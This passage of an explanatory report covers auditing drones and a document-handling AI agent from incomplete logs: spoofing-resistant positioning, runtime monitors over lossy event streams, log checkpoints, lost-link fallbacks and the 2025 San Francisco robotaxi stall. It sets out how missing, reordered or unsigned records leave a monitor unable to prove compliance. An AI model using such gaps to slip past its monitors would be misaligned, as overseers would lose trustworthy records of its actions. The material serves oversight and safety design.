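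AliDrone doesn't protect against spoofing, and Liu and colleagues note that defending against it is harder when the attacker owns the drone. They acknowledge that an operator could replace the prototype's plug-in receiver with a device that outputs false positions, which the protected hardware would then sign. They recommend building the receiver into that hardware. Even then, the signatures would only show where the hardware was, which in the researchers' own tests was in a car. The auditor would still need some reason to believe that it was on the drone.

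### Authenticated satellite signals

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, now offers some protection against spoofing. Its OSNMA service adds authentication codes to the navigation data that the satellites broadcast, including their orbits and the time. The satellites release the key for each code later. A forger who waits for the key is too late, because receivers reject data whose timing doesn't match their own clocks.

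The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) describes two limits of this protection. OSNMA authenticates the data but not the ranging, which is the measurement of the distance to each satellite. A receiver needs both to calculate its position, so the service can't guarantee that the position is genuine. It also doesn't work in real time, which matters little for auditing the log after the flight but more for a monitor that has to stop the drone before it reaches the boundary.

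OSNMA also depends on a trustworthy clock in the receiver. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* that two commercial and two experimental receivers accepted false positions as authentic when their clocks were not trustworthy.

OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), all trucks and buses newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have a tachograph (a device that records driving) that supports OSNMA. The EU also plans to authenticate the navigation data of GPS, the American system. GPS had no comparable service of its own in July 2025. The RNT Foundation's *Galileo OSNMA Initial Service is now Operational!* (2025) reported that month that a US advisory board had recommended one.

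Another Galileo service will authenticate the ranging signal itself. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes internal tests that began in December 2025 and a plan to encrypt the signal on almost all the satellites by the end of 2026. In July 2026, the centre still listed the service among future developments, so the survey company can't yet rely on it.

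### Independent tracking

Someone on the ground could also track the drone without relying on its receiver. *Hardware-Assisted Privacy Enforcement in Commercial Drone-as-a-Service Applications* (Liu, 2021), a dissertation by AliDrone's lead author, lists radar, microphones, cameras and radio detectors as ways to do this. Most are expensive. One detection system from the drone manufacturer DJI cost $340,000, plus $44,000 a year for maintenance, which an airport might pay but a homeowner worried about a neighbour's drone won't.

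The United States and the EU already require drones to broadcast their identity and position. But Fu, Torrico Morón and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Alice Really in Wonderland?* that these systems check the identity and not the position. They built a prototype in which radios at known points on the ground measure their distance from the drone by timing messages to and from it. Software then compares the result with the position the drone reports, allowing a difference of 1 metre. It confirmed the drone's position on all four occasions they describe, at short range. The tests show that the method can accept true positions, but not how well it would detect false ones.

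Independent fixes also come at intervals, so they must meet the same alibi condition. Suppose a radar locates the survey drone every four seconds, with an error of up to 20 metres. The drone can fly 80 metres between fixes, and the errors in two consecutive fixes can add another 40. The two fixes must therefore average more than 60 metres inside the boundary to show that the drone stayed inside between them.

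Even a single radar fix is useful if the drone's own log has a 30-second gap. If the fix lies outside the ellipse, after allowing for error, at least one of the records or the assumed top speed is wrong. If it lies inside and was taken halfway through the gap, it splits the gap into two of 15 seconds. For each of these, *d₁* + *d₂* must exceed 300 metres plus the allowance for error, compared with 600 for the original gap.

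## What can be concluded when telemetry is late or missing?

A 30-second gap in the drone's log at least limits how far the drone could have flown. An empty hour in the document agent's log sets no such limit, because the agent could have sent no emails in that hour or a thousand. There are three possible explanations for the empty hour:

- nothing happened;
- something happened, but nobody recorded it;
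- something happened and a record of it exists, but the record hasn't arrived.

It matters whether a missing record is late or was never written, because waiting can help an auditor only if the record exists.

### Telling silence from loss

The simplest way to detect missing records is to give every record a sequence number. If the auditor has records 41, 42 and 45, then 43 and 44 once existed and are either late or lost. If 42 and 43 were written an hour apart, the logging program wrote nothing in between. But numbering can't reveal an action that the program left out, because a program that numbers only what it saves leaves no gap in the sequence. Numbering also can't show whether a record 46 exists if 45 is the newest one the auditor has.

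A regular "still running" record, called a heartbeat, helps show whether records are missing from the end of the log. Suppose each heartbeat includes the number of the program's latest record. A heartbeat containing "45" shows that record 46 didn't exist when the program sent it. If the heartbeats stop, the link, the program or the whole computer may have failed, and a remote observer can't tell which. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) likewise treats a component's permanent crash as a case of lost messages.

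To detect an action that the program never recorded, the auditor needs a count from a second writer, such as the mail gateway.

| What the auditor has | What it shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Records 42 and 43, written an hour apart | The program wrote nothing in between | Whether it left out an action |
| Records 42 and 45, with none between | Two more records existed | What they contained, and whether they will arrive |
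| Heartbeats that still give 45 as the latest number | No newer record is on its way | Whether the program left out an action |
| No heartbeats | The link, the program or the computer failed | Everything since the last heartbeat |
| Three emails in the gateway's count, two in the agent's log | The agent's log lacks an email | Who sent it, and why it is missing |

Monitoring software often ignores these differences. Runtime verification automatically checks a stream of events against a rule, usually while the system runs. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) points out that the standard method treats a missing fact as a false one. Its example is a simulated rover that inspects waste barrels at a nuclear facility. One rule forbids the rover to return to base unless there is gamma radiation. In the sample run, the rover returns to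 base and the events contain no radiation reading, so a standard monitor reports a violation. But the sensor may have failed, or its message may have been lost.

Another rule for the same run requires the rover to inspect a barrel, find no cut in it and go on to the next. The standard monitor reports success because no cut appears in the events, but a broken camera would leave the same events. Ferrando and Malvone therefore store "radiation" and "no radiation" as separate facts. If neither arrives, the monitor treats the answer as unknown and can't use it to reach a verdict.

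### Keeping every possible state

Consider the rule "no release before approval", where a release is an email that sends one particular draft outside the company. A monitor for this rule needs three states:

- *W* (waiting): there has been no approval and no release;
- *P* (permitted): the approval came first;
- *V* (violation): a release came first.

An approval moves the monitor from *W* to *P*, and a release moves it from *W* to *V*. Nothing moves it out of *P* or *V*.

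With a full log, the monitor is always in exactly one state. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) describes a monitor that handles missing events by keeping a set of all the states the system could be in. Each gap adds states to the set, and the monitor updates every state in the set when a later event arrives. It reports a violation only when the set contains nothing but *V*.

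Suppose the monitor starts in *W*, then there is a gap, then a release. After the gap, all three states are possible. The release moves *W* to *V* and leaves *P* and *V* unchanged, so the possible states are now *P* and *V*, and the verdict is undecidable.

Other records can rule out some of those states. The mail gateway may have counted the releases during the gap, and the authorization server may have logged the approvals.

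| Extra evidence about the gap | Possible states after the gap | After the release | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *W*, *P*, *V* | *P*, *V* | Undecidable |
| No release | *W*, *P* | *P*, *V* | Undecidable |
| An approval | *P*, *V* | *P*, *V* | Undecidable |
| An approval and no release | *P* | *P* | Supported |
| No approval | *W*, *V* | *V* | Contradicted |

The approval alone isn't enough because the agent could have released the draft during the gap, before the approval came, and again afterwards. The gateway's count of zero rules that out. In the last row, the auditor can prove a violation without knowing what else happened in the gap, provided the approval log is complete.

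The position of a gap matters more than its length. If the approval arrived before the gap, the monitor was already in *P*, and even a week of missing records wouldn't change the verdict for that draft. A violation can also be certain despite a gap. If the log shows a file read, then a gap, then a send, the agent broke Schneider's rule "no send after a file read", whatever the gap contained.

Kushwaha and colleagues state the method for any rule with a finite number of states. Let *S* be the set of possible states, *y* what the monitor has just received, and *δ*(*q*, *w*) the state that the rule reaches from state *q* after events *w*. The new set is

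*S′* = { *δ*(*q*, *w*) : *q* is in *S*, and *w* is a series of events that could have produced *y* }.

They prove that this monitor never reports a false violation, and that no other monitor without false alarms catches more real ones.

Which events could have produced *y* depends on how the loss happens. The paper describes five loss models.

| Loss model | What the monitor still receives | Effect on the release rule |
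|---|---|---|
| Dropped count | The number of missing events | Two missing events could be an approval and a release, in either order |
| Silent drop | No sign of the loss | An approval or a release could be missing before any record |
| Count by type | How many events of each type are missing, but not their order | "One approval, no release" settles the matter, but "one of each" doesn't |
| Merged objects | The event, but not which object it concerned | The approval may have been for another draft |
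| Missing loop events | One marker for everything that happened in a program's loop | Depends on what the loop could have done |

Count by type comes from earlier work on compressing event records for a slow network. It suits a system with a poor link because a few bytes can rule out most of the possible states.

The researchers tested the dropped-count model on 26 rules for Java programs, using random series of events. In the mildest setting, monitoring had a 10% chance of switching off at each step and missed three events on average. In the harshest, it had a 30% chance of switching off and missed six on average. For series of 5 to 10 events, the monitor caught between 60% and 95% of violations in the mildest setting, depending on the rule, and between 15% and 71% in the harshest, where it received only about half the events. It raised no false alarms, as expected from the proof.

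The percentages come from simulations in which every event was equally likely, so they are weak evidence about real systems. The proof also assumes that the loss model is correct. If a faulty counter reports two missing events when there were five, the monitor may report a violation that did not happen.

This monitor can prove a violation but not compliance. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a second monitor that can prove compliance. It raises an alarm whenever a violation is possible, so if it stays silent to the end of the period, the system followed the rule. An auditor who runs both can conclude "contradicted" if the first monitor proves a violation, "supported" if the second stays silent, and "undecidable" otherwise.

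### When the gaps are invisible

The discussion so far assumes that the auditor knows where the gaps are. *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021) assumes that the monitor has no information about where records were affected, only that the link sometimes loses, corrupts, repeats or reorders them. The paper calls a verdict trustworthy if the original records would have led to the same verdict.

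If the records show a violation of the rule "never email a newspaper", that finding can be trusted even if the link loses, repeats or reorders records. But if the link can lose records, finding no violation doesn't show that the system followed the rule.

Verdicts on the rule "no release before approval" are far more fragile. If the approval record is lost, the monitor reports a violation that never happened. If the record of an early release is lost, the monitor accepts a run that broke the rule. If the link swaps the two records, the monitor gets their order wrong. Only repeated records are harmless. If the link can corrupt records undetected, no useful verdict about any rule can be trusted, because any record could have been changed into any other.

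They also prove that a rule which is immune to one lost record is immune to any number. A radio that loses slightly fewer records therefore doesn't help with a rule that isn't immune, but changing the record format does. The 2019 work on out-of-order streams suggests adding a cryptographic hash to each message to detect tampering. If the receiver discards messages that fail the check, corrupted messages become lost messages. Sequence numbers let the receiver remove duplicates, restore the original order, and see where messages are missing and how many. The auditor can then use the method of Kushwaha and colleagues.

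*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) provides a common language for such results. Its logic has an operator for each of the four faults and a "determines" operator for what can be concluded from the observed events. The fault operators can be combined, repeated or reversed. Reversing the loss operator gives the original records that could have produced the ones received, which is what an auditor has to work out. The paper is theoretical and does not test any system. It should mainly help researchers compare the field's several competing definitions of what a monitor can check. It does mention that dropped telemetry from drones can cause spurious readings, which force engineers to adjust monitors by hand.

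Late records, unlike lost ones, can still change an "undecidable" verdict, so that verdict should include the time the monitor gave it. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a monitor that gives a verdict as soon as it has received enough records to decide, whatever order they arrive in. It handled hundreds of events a second. Later records cannot change a definite verdict from such a monitor, as long as the monitor's assumptions about the link hold.

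### Storing records and sending them later

A system that expects outages can store its records and forward them when the link returns. Suppose a long-range drone writes 100 kB of records a second, and its main radio link fails for two hours. By the end it has stored

100 kB/s × 7,200 s = 720 MB.

If the link comes back at only 8 kB/s, sending all this takes 90,000 seconds, or 25 hours. Even that assumes that the drone has landed and stopped writing. While it flies, it adds 100 kB a second and sends 8, so the backlog grows. In general, a backlog of *B* clears in

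*B* / (*c* − *p*) seconds,

where *c* is the speed of the link and *p* the rate at which the system writes new records. If *p* is as large as *c*, the backlog never clears. At the landing site, a 1 MB/s connection would transfer the 720 MB in 12 minutes.

Suppose the drone also has a weak satellite channel that works throughout the outage. A checkpoint, the short hash that depends on every record so far, is 32 bytes long. Sending one every minute uses 3,840 bytes in two hours, or about half a byte a second. Adding an 8-byte record count and a 64-byte signature to each checkpoint brings the total to just under two bytes a second.

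The checkpoints fix what the log contains before anyone on the ground has read it. When the full log arrives the next day, the auditor can check it against them. Only the records written since the last checkpoint, at most a minute's worth or 6 MB, could have been altered without detection. The checkpoints can't replace the log if it never arrives.

With a little more capacity, the drone should send whatever is most likely to change a verdict. A sensible order is:

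1. checkpoints, with counts of the important types of event, such as "one approval, no release";
2. the records of approvals, refusals, releases and changes of policy;
3. the position fixes that the alibi test needs;
4. everything else, such as camera images, which can wait until landing.

The fixes need very little capacity. When the survey drone was 50 metres inside its boundary, it needed one about every five seconds. If a signed fix takes 100 bytes, that is 20 bytes a second, or 0.25% of the capacity of even the 8 kB/s link.

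According to Kauffman and colleagues, data from the Mars Science Laboratory rover arrive out of order, and some low-priority messages arrive days late. They say that if a link guarantees delivery of high-priority messages and loses only others, a monitor may be able to check rules that it couldn't check if any message might go missing. For the release rule, messages reporting approvals and releases should therefore have high priority.

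The drone also has to decide what to keep. At 100 kB a second, a 64 GB memory card fills in about a week. Overwriting the oldest records would erase the start of the outage, of which nobody else has a copy. It is better to delete the bulky, less important records first and log how many of each type have gone, so that the auditor faces a count by type and not a silent drop. Deleting a record would normally break the hash chain. The designer can avoid this by putting each record's hash into the chain in place of the record itself:

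*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *H*(*rᵢ*)).

The drone can then delete a large image *rᵢ*, keep the 32 bytes of *H*(*rᵢ*), and still have a chain that an auditor can check.

The drone should keep each important record it sends until it receives a signed acknowledgement that identifies the last record the receiver has stored. Alshammari and Bahsi warn that messages may be delayed, omitted or replaced on the way.

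### Reconciling the logs

When the link returns, the two sides have to combine several incomplete logs:

1. The ground station sends the number of the last record it holds, and the drone sends the missing ones.
2. The ground station removes duplicates and sorts the records by sequence number, not by time of arrival.
3. It checks the chain against every checkpoint that arrived during the outage.
4. It compares the result with outside records of the same period, such as a gateway log or radar fixes.
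5. It runs the monitors again over the combined records and keeps the earlier verdicts beside the new ones.

If the company has since changed its signing keys, the auditor needs the old public keys to check the older records. Alshammari and Bahsi require organizations to preserve each replaced key, along with the dates it was valid.

Clocks are harder to reconcile. Suppose the document agent's computer can't reach the log server or the company's time server for two days but can still send email. Its clock was right when the outage began and is six seconds fast when it ends. On the second morning, the authorization server logged an approval at 10:02:11, and the agent logged the release at 10:02:14. If the agent's clock was up to six seconds fast by then, the release happened between 10:02:08 and 10:02:14, so the auditor can't tell from the two times whether the approval came first. The auditor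 could estimate the clock's error by assuming that it drifted at a steady rate, but a change in temperature could have altered that rate.

A link between the approval and release records is better evidence of their order than their timestamps are. If the authorization server creates a random grant identifier at approval and the release record contains it, the release must have come after the approval. This works only if nobody could have added the identifier to the release record afterwards, which a checkpoint can show.

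Checkpoints also help date records. According to Alshammari and Bahsi, the creation time on a signed checkpoint is only the signer's claim. The client can independently note when the checkpoint arrived, and every record the checkpoint covers must be older than that. If the client can send the system a fresh random number, every later record in the chain must be newer than that number. Together, the number and the arrival time limit when, by the client's clock, a record between them could have been made, whatever the system's clock shows. The original times should stay in the log, with corrections added as new records, because someone who overwrites them could also hide a change in the order of records.

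### If not even checkpoints get out

If the satellite channel also fails, no outsider can confirm what the drone's log contained during the two hours. Changing the key after every entry protects earlier records from a thief, but not from a company that kept a copy of the starting key.

How much this matters depends on who could have edited the log. While the drone is flying without a link, its operator can't edit the log, and only software on board could. If the drone automatically sends a checkpoint to the client as soon as the link returns, before anyone has handled the drone, the remaining doubt is mostly about whether that software altered the log. If the company collects the memory card first, or if the machine is an office computer that staff can use during the outage, the log for those two hours is only the company's own account.

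A violation in such a log is still strong evidence, since the company had little reason to invent one. If the log shows no violations, the verdict is undecidable unless outside records cover the same period. The alibi test can't replace those records, because a vehicle moving at 20 metres a second can travel 144 kilometres during a two-hour outage. To pass the test, the distances to the boundary from the last fix before the outage and the first fix after it would have to add up to more than that.

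If the drone never comes back, the count in its last checkpoint shows how many records existed at that moment, but not what happened afterwards. Jamming, a crash and an operator switching off the radio all look the same from the ground, although other users of the same frequency may be able to say whether their links failed at the same time.

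## What should a vehicle do when it loses contact with its operator?

A drone that stops receiving messages cannot determine whether the fault is in its own radio, the operator's radio or somewhere between them, or how long it will last. Its designers therefore have to choose a response in advance that is acceptable whatever the cause. The drone starts that response when it has had no valid contact with its operator for a set time, a condition called the lost-link state.

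### From the first missed message to the next command

Suppose the survey drone's ground station sends it a signed heartbeat every second. A simple lost-link procedure has five steps.

1. When a heartbeat fails to arrive, the drone starts a timer and carries on with the survey.
2. If a valid heartbeat arrives in time, the drone resets the timer. Otherwise it enters the lost-link state.
3. It continues only with work that the operator approved for this situation before take-off, such as finishing the current pass over a field.
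4. If the silence goes on, it ends the task by hovering, flying home or landing.
5. When heartbeats return, it reports its position and condition and waits for the operator to take over.

The heartbeat should come from the program the operator uses to control the drone. If the radio generates it instead, heartbeats will keep arriving after that program crashes. Each side's heartbeats should also include the number of the last heartbeat it received from the other. Otherwise, a drone whose downlink had failed would still receive heartbeats and carry on as normal, although its operator could no longer see where it was.

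Losing the link doesn't expand the drone's authority, so the entire lost-link procedure must stay within what the drone was already authorized to do. Even flying home can exceed that authority. If the marked area is L-shaped, with the drone at one end and its landing site at the other, the direct route crosses land outside the area. The operator has to plan a route around the corner or get permission for the shortcut. The 40-minute limit also still applies. If the flight home and landing take three and a half minutes, the drone must turn back by minute 36½, even if the link seems likely to recover.

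The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps following the pilot's last commands after a radio failure, altering them just enough to keep the aircraft inside its permitted area. This can prevent a violation during a short outage. But the last command may have been a turn that the pilot meant to end two seconds later, and in a long outage the aircraft still has to land somewhere.

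Hovering gives the link time to recover, but it drains the battery, and most fixed-wing aircraft can't do it. Flying home usually takes the drone back towards good radio coverage, but the drone needs to know its position, and a jammer may block the satellite signals along with the control link. Landing at once needs neither a link nor much battery, but the drone may be over a lake or a playground. The designer therefore has to rank the options. The drone might fly home if it knows its position and has enough battery, otherwise land at the nearest site that the operator approved, and descend on the spot only if it can reach neither.

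When the link returns, it may deliver old commands that are no longer safe to follow. Suppose the operator orders the drone to the north corner just as the link fails. The radio system stores the command and delivers it three minutes later, when another drone is working there. The command is genuine, so it passes the signature check. An expiry time would stop it if the operator's and drone's clocks were both right. Alternatively, the drone can send a new random number when contact resumes and accept only commands that contain it. This needs no clock, and it blocks commands sent before the break because they can't contain the new number. The drone should also stay in the lost-link state until the link has been steady for several seconds, or an unreliable link will make it switch back and forth between two plans.

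### How long should it wait?

Suppose the link loses each heartbeat with probability *p* = 0.1, independently of the others, and the drone reacts after *k* misses in a row. Each such run begins just after a heartbeat that did arrive. With 3,600 heartbeats an hour, the expected number of false alarms per hour is therefore about

3,600 × (1 − *p*) × *p*ᵏ.

| Misses before the drone reacts | False alarms per hour | Distance flown by then at 20 m/s |
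|---|---|---|
| 1 | 324 | 20 m |
| 2 | 32 | 40 m |
| 3 | 3.2 | 60 m |
| 4 | 0.32 | 80 m |
| 6 | 0.003 | 120 m |

Waiting for one more missed heartbeat cuts false alarms tenfold but lets the drone fly another 20 metres. Waiting for six looks like a good choice, with one false alarm in about 300 hours of flying. The drone then needs 50 metres to brake, so if it has no boundary monitor of its own and is flying straight at the boundary, it must be at least 170 metres inside when the last heartbeat arrives.

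But radio losses are rarely independent. A hill, a building or the drone's own body in a turn can block every heartbeat for many seconds. Suppose the link still loses 10% of heartbeats, but in bursts averaging ten seconds, with the same chance of ending each second. The 360 lost heartbeats an hour form 36 bursts. A burst lasts for at least six misses with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the six-miss rule gives about 21 alarms an hour instead of 0.003. To get back to 0.003, the drone would have to wait about 90 seconds before raising an alarm, and it could fly 1,800 metres in that time.

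The average loss rate is therefore not enough to set the timer. The operator has to measure how long outages last where the drone will fly. It also helps to have two timers, with a less disruptive response on the short one and a more disruptive response on the long one. In the example with bursts, the drone could stop and hover after three misses, within 110 metres of where it received its last heartbeat, and fly home only after 90 seconds. It would hover about 29 times an hour and lose roughly five minutes of work, but it would almost never abandon a flight unnecessarily.

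How long a drone can safely wait depends on what could go wrong in the meantime. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026) calculate this time for a motor fault in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*. A six-rotor drone that loses thrust on one side takes roughly 0.08 to 0.15 seconds to tip past 30 degrees, beyond which it may not recover. No operator could react in that time, so onboard equipment has to respond.

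How long a drone can safely fly without contact depends on what it relies on the operator to do. A minute may be harmless if the drone can avoid obstacles and stay within its boundary by itself. But if only the operator can keep it clear of a helicopter, even three seconds may be too long, and no timeout setting can make up for the drone's lack of a sensor to detect other aircraft.

### Reaching a minimal risk condition

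A lost-link procedure should end in a minimal risk condition, a stable state, such as a vehicle stopped off the road, that a system enters when it cannot safely continue. Zheng and colleagues define it with two sets of states. *Safe* contains the states that break no safety limit, given the fault that has occurred. *MRC* is a part of *Safe* in which the vehicle can remain. If *x(t)* is the vehicle's state *t* seconds after the fault, a fail-safe response is valid if there is a finite time *K* such that

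*x(t)* is in *Safe* for every *t* from 0 to *K*, and

*x(t)* is in *MRC* for every *t* from *K* onwards.

The vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition safely and be able to remain in it. A car that brakes so hard that a lorry hits it from behind has not reached it safely. For the survey drone, that condition is normally being on the ground with its motors off. Hovering doesn't qualify, because the battery runs out.

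A link can fail at any moment, so the vehicle should always be able to reach a safe state without it. Zheng and colleagues' review describes planners that keep checking that a safe stop is still possible within a fixed time. The check assumes that other road users behave as the model predicts. Other planners in the review prepare for several outcomes at once by planning one shared path that later branches. A drone about to fly behind a hill could use this method to choose a path that lets it either continue the survey or turn for home, then decide once it knows whether it still has a link.

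A fail-safe design gives up the task and goes to a minimal risk condition, while a fail-operational design continues at reduced capability. For example, a car with a spare braking system can keep driving slowly after the main one fails. Similarly, a vehicle that loses its link can continue if it has a second radio network or can operate without a person's answer.

Giacomossi and colleagues combine the two designs in a swarm of search-and-rescue drones. Each drone has a monitor on separate hardware, which rates its navigation, propulsion and communication as nominal, degraded or failed. If heartbeats stop for too long or the signal becomes too weak, the monitor sends the drone back to base. If satellite positioning becomes too poor, it lands the drone. The other drones then take over the abandoned part of the search, which makes the swarm fail-operational while each drone is fail-safe. A drone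 with no link can't report its own fault, so the others have to infer it from the missing heartbeats.

Nobody has built or flown this design. The researchers calculate that it could keep uncontrolled crashes below one per ten million flight hours if the monitor catches more than 99.91% of flight-critical faults. Zheng and colleagues point out that the spare systems in fail-operational designs add weight, and that the logic for switching between them can itself fail.

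The extra cost is justified where stopping is dangerous or impossible. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, and a ship that stops its engines drifts. A car stopped in a motorway lane or outside a fire station endangers other people, though designers often treat stopping as safe because a car can stop almost anywhere.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, thinks the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition is too weak. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that he has argued for four years for a "floor" under the condition in SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. The standard requires a level 4 system to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith writes that a robotaxi arguably belongs in level 3 if it waits for remote help in a live traffic lane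 where a human driver would not stop.

### What the rules ask of different vehicles

Aviation rules mostly let the operator choose the manoeuvre but require it to be predictable. Under the FAA's air traffic control procedures, an unmanned aircraft that has lost its link can transmit the code 7400 from its transponder, the device that identifies it on controllers' screens. The operator programs the lost-link route in advance, so controllers can look up where the aircraft will go and keep other aircraft out of its way.

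Small drones usually have no transponder, and Part 107, the FAA's main set of rules for them, prescribes no lost-link manoeuvre. The pilot must check the control link before take-off and make sure that the drone would pose no undue hazard if control failed for any reason. The European Union requires more of manufacturers. Under its Delegated Regulation 2019/945, untethered drones in classes such as C2 and C3 must be designed with a reliable way to recover a lost link or, if that fails, to end the flight in a way that reduces harm to other people.

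In the International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships, a "fallback state" is a state that designers prepare for a ship that can no longer stay within its planned operating conditions. A single fallback state is unlikely to work for a whole voyage. A ship can anchor near the coast but not in mid-ocean, where holding its position takes power. If it keeps moving slowly through a shipping lane, it has to avoid other ships without help from shore.

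Spacecraft use much longer timers. A command-loss timer restarts whenever the spacecraft receives a valid command, and if it runs out, the spacecraft switches to another receiver in case the current one has failed. In April 1978, the controllers of NASA's Voyager 2 sent no command for about a week, so the timer ran out and the spacecraft switched to its backup receiver, which was defective. Later it switched back, and the main receiver failed for good. After another week the timer triggered a switch to the backup again, and the controllers learned to work with it. The first switch was unnecessary because the main receiver was still working, but the second saved the mission.

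Weapons raise a different problem, because the main danger is that the system will carry on and make decisions that belong to a person. The 2012 edition of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if the link was degraded or lost, they could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. Both that edition and the January 2023 one also require weapons to complete an attack within the time the commander intended, and otherwise to break it off or get further input from an operator. The 2023 edition adds a limit on the geographic area. A weapon with no link can't get further input, so it has to break off if it can't complete the attack within these limits.

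Germany has one of the clearest rules for driverless cars that lose contact. Its Road Traffic Act requires a car to put itself into a minimal risk condition, which means stopping, if the radio link to its technical supervisor breaks. But if a city's mobile network fails, the rule will make every driverless car there stop at about the same time.

In the United States, companies have more freedom. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators about their remote assistance, in which a person advises a car over the network. His office reported that connection delays varied between companies, and that the companies seemed to be deciding for themselves how much delay was dangerous. All of them claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office said a federal investigation of a Waymo incident cast doubt on this. Markey was preparing a bill on the subject and is not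 neutral, but the companies' own answers support the finding about delays.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote-assistance agent that it is safe to go and waits until the agent answers.

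In January, a Waymo representative told a regulatory conference that the number of stalled cars and the blackout timeline were confidential, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed the main numbers in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a stoppage. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or first responders had to retrieve it.

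The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported at least 63 retrievals, which fits that percentage. It also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as cars. Waymo adds that not all the stops happened at dark traffic lights, and that some were due to ordinary congestion or erratic driving by others.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed jointly with the city's emergency, fire and police departments, lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the Saturday before. Together, the two filings give the following timeline.

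| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From noon | Waymo detects some dark traffic lights but has no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation where the power cut began and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
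| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a Waymo car then blocks on the way |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The largest number of incident reports reaches the city |

#### Dark signals, overload or lost connections?

Dark traffic lights triggered the requests, but they don't fully explain the long stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement from the week of the power cut, says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars had been crossing them for hours before the serious trouble began.

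Waymo's main explanation is that the requests arrived faster than its agents could answer them. Waymo (2026) says it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If the same number had been on duty in December and all had worked on San Francisco, each would have handled about 12 of the 829 cars.

Even a slight overload produces long waits if it lasts. Suppose the agents can answer 60 requests a minute and 66 arrive. After an hour, 360 cars are waiting, and the next car waits six minutes. The stopped cars also cause congestion, which can lead to more stops and more requests. Before Waymo had explained the incident, Smith speculated that poor sorting of requests could make such delays worse. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents freed them would have mattered.

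Connectivity's role is less certain. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had also knocked out cellular networks. The San Francisco Standard's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) quotes a Waymo spokesperson who said that the scale of the outage and its "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. But Waymo blamed only the backlog in its statement the next day, and its filing to the commission doesn't mention connectivity either, even in answer to a direct question about causes.

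Connections can't have failed everywhere, because Waymo received the surge of requests. Most likely, the dark traffic signals triggered the requests and the overload caused most of the long waits, while poor connections made some of them longer. This explanation rests largely on Waymo's own account. The overload doesn't explain the car at the substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge.

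Investigators could probably determine from Waymo's logs how much each cause contributed. They would need to know when the car sent each request, when the server received it, when an agent opened and answered it, and when the answer reached the car. A long gap between sending and receipt would point to the network, while one between receipt and opening would point to too few agents. If the car stayed put after a prompt answer, the cause would be the car or the traffic around it. The published figures include none of these times, and according to the SFCTA, Waymo declined to tell a city hearing in March 2026 how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

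An ordinary heartbeat would not have detected the overload, because the server could have answered every car each second while no person was free to help. A car that depends on human advice therefore needs a timer for the person's answer as well as one for the link, and a plan for when the answer timer runs out.

#### Who bears the risk when a car stops?

Waiting at a dark intersection protects a car from driving into crossing traffic, but it can shift the risk to people who need the road. According to SFMTA, the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire engine or similar unit on its way to a burning building, and a third delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency acknowledges that these records weren't designed to measure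 the effect of driverless cars, and that it is hard to separate that effect from the power cut's. It doesn't say whether the delays harmed anyone.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. That distinction is useful but hard to draw here, because the software made the cars wait for an answer and the company had too few people to give it. An agent can clear up one waiting car in a minute, but hundreds of cars following the same rule in the same power cut all need an agent at once. Engineers therefore have to test a fallback on the whole fleet, in the conditions most likely to trigger it everywhere.

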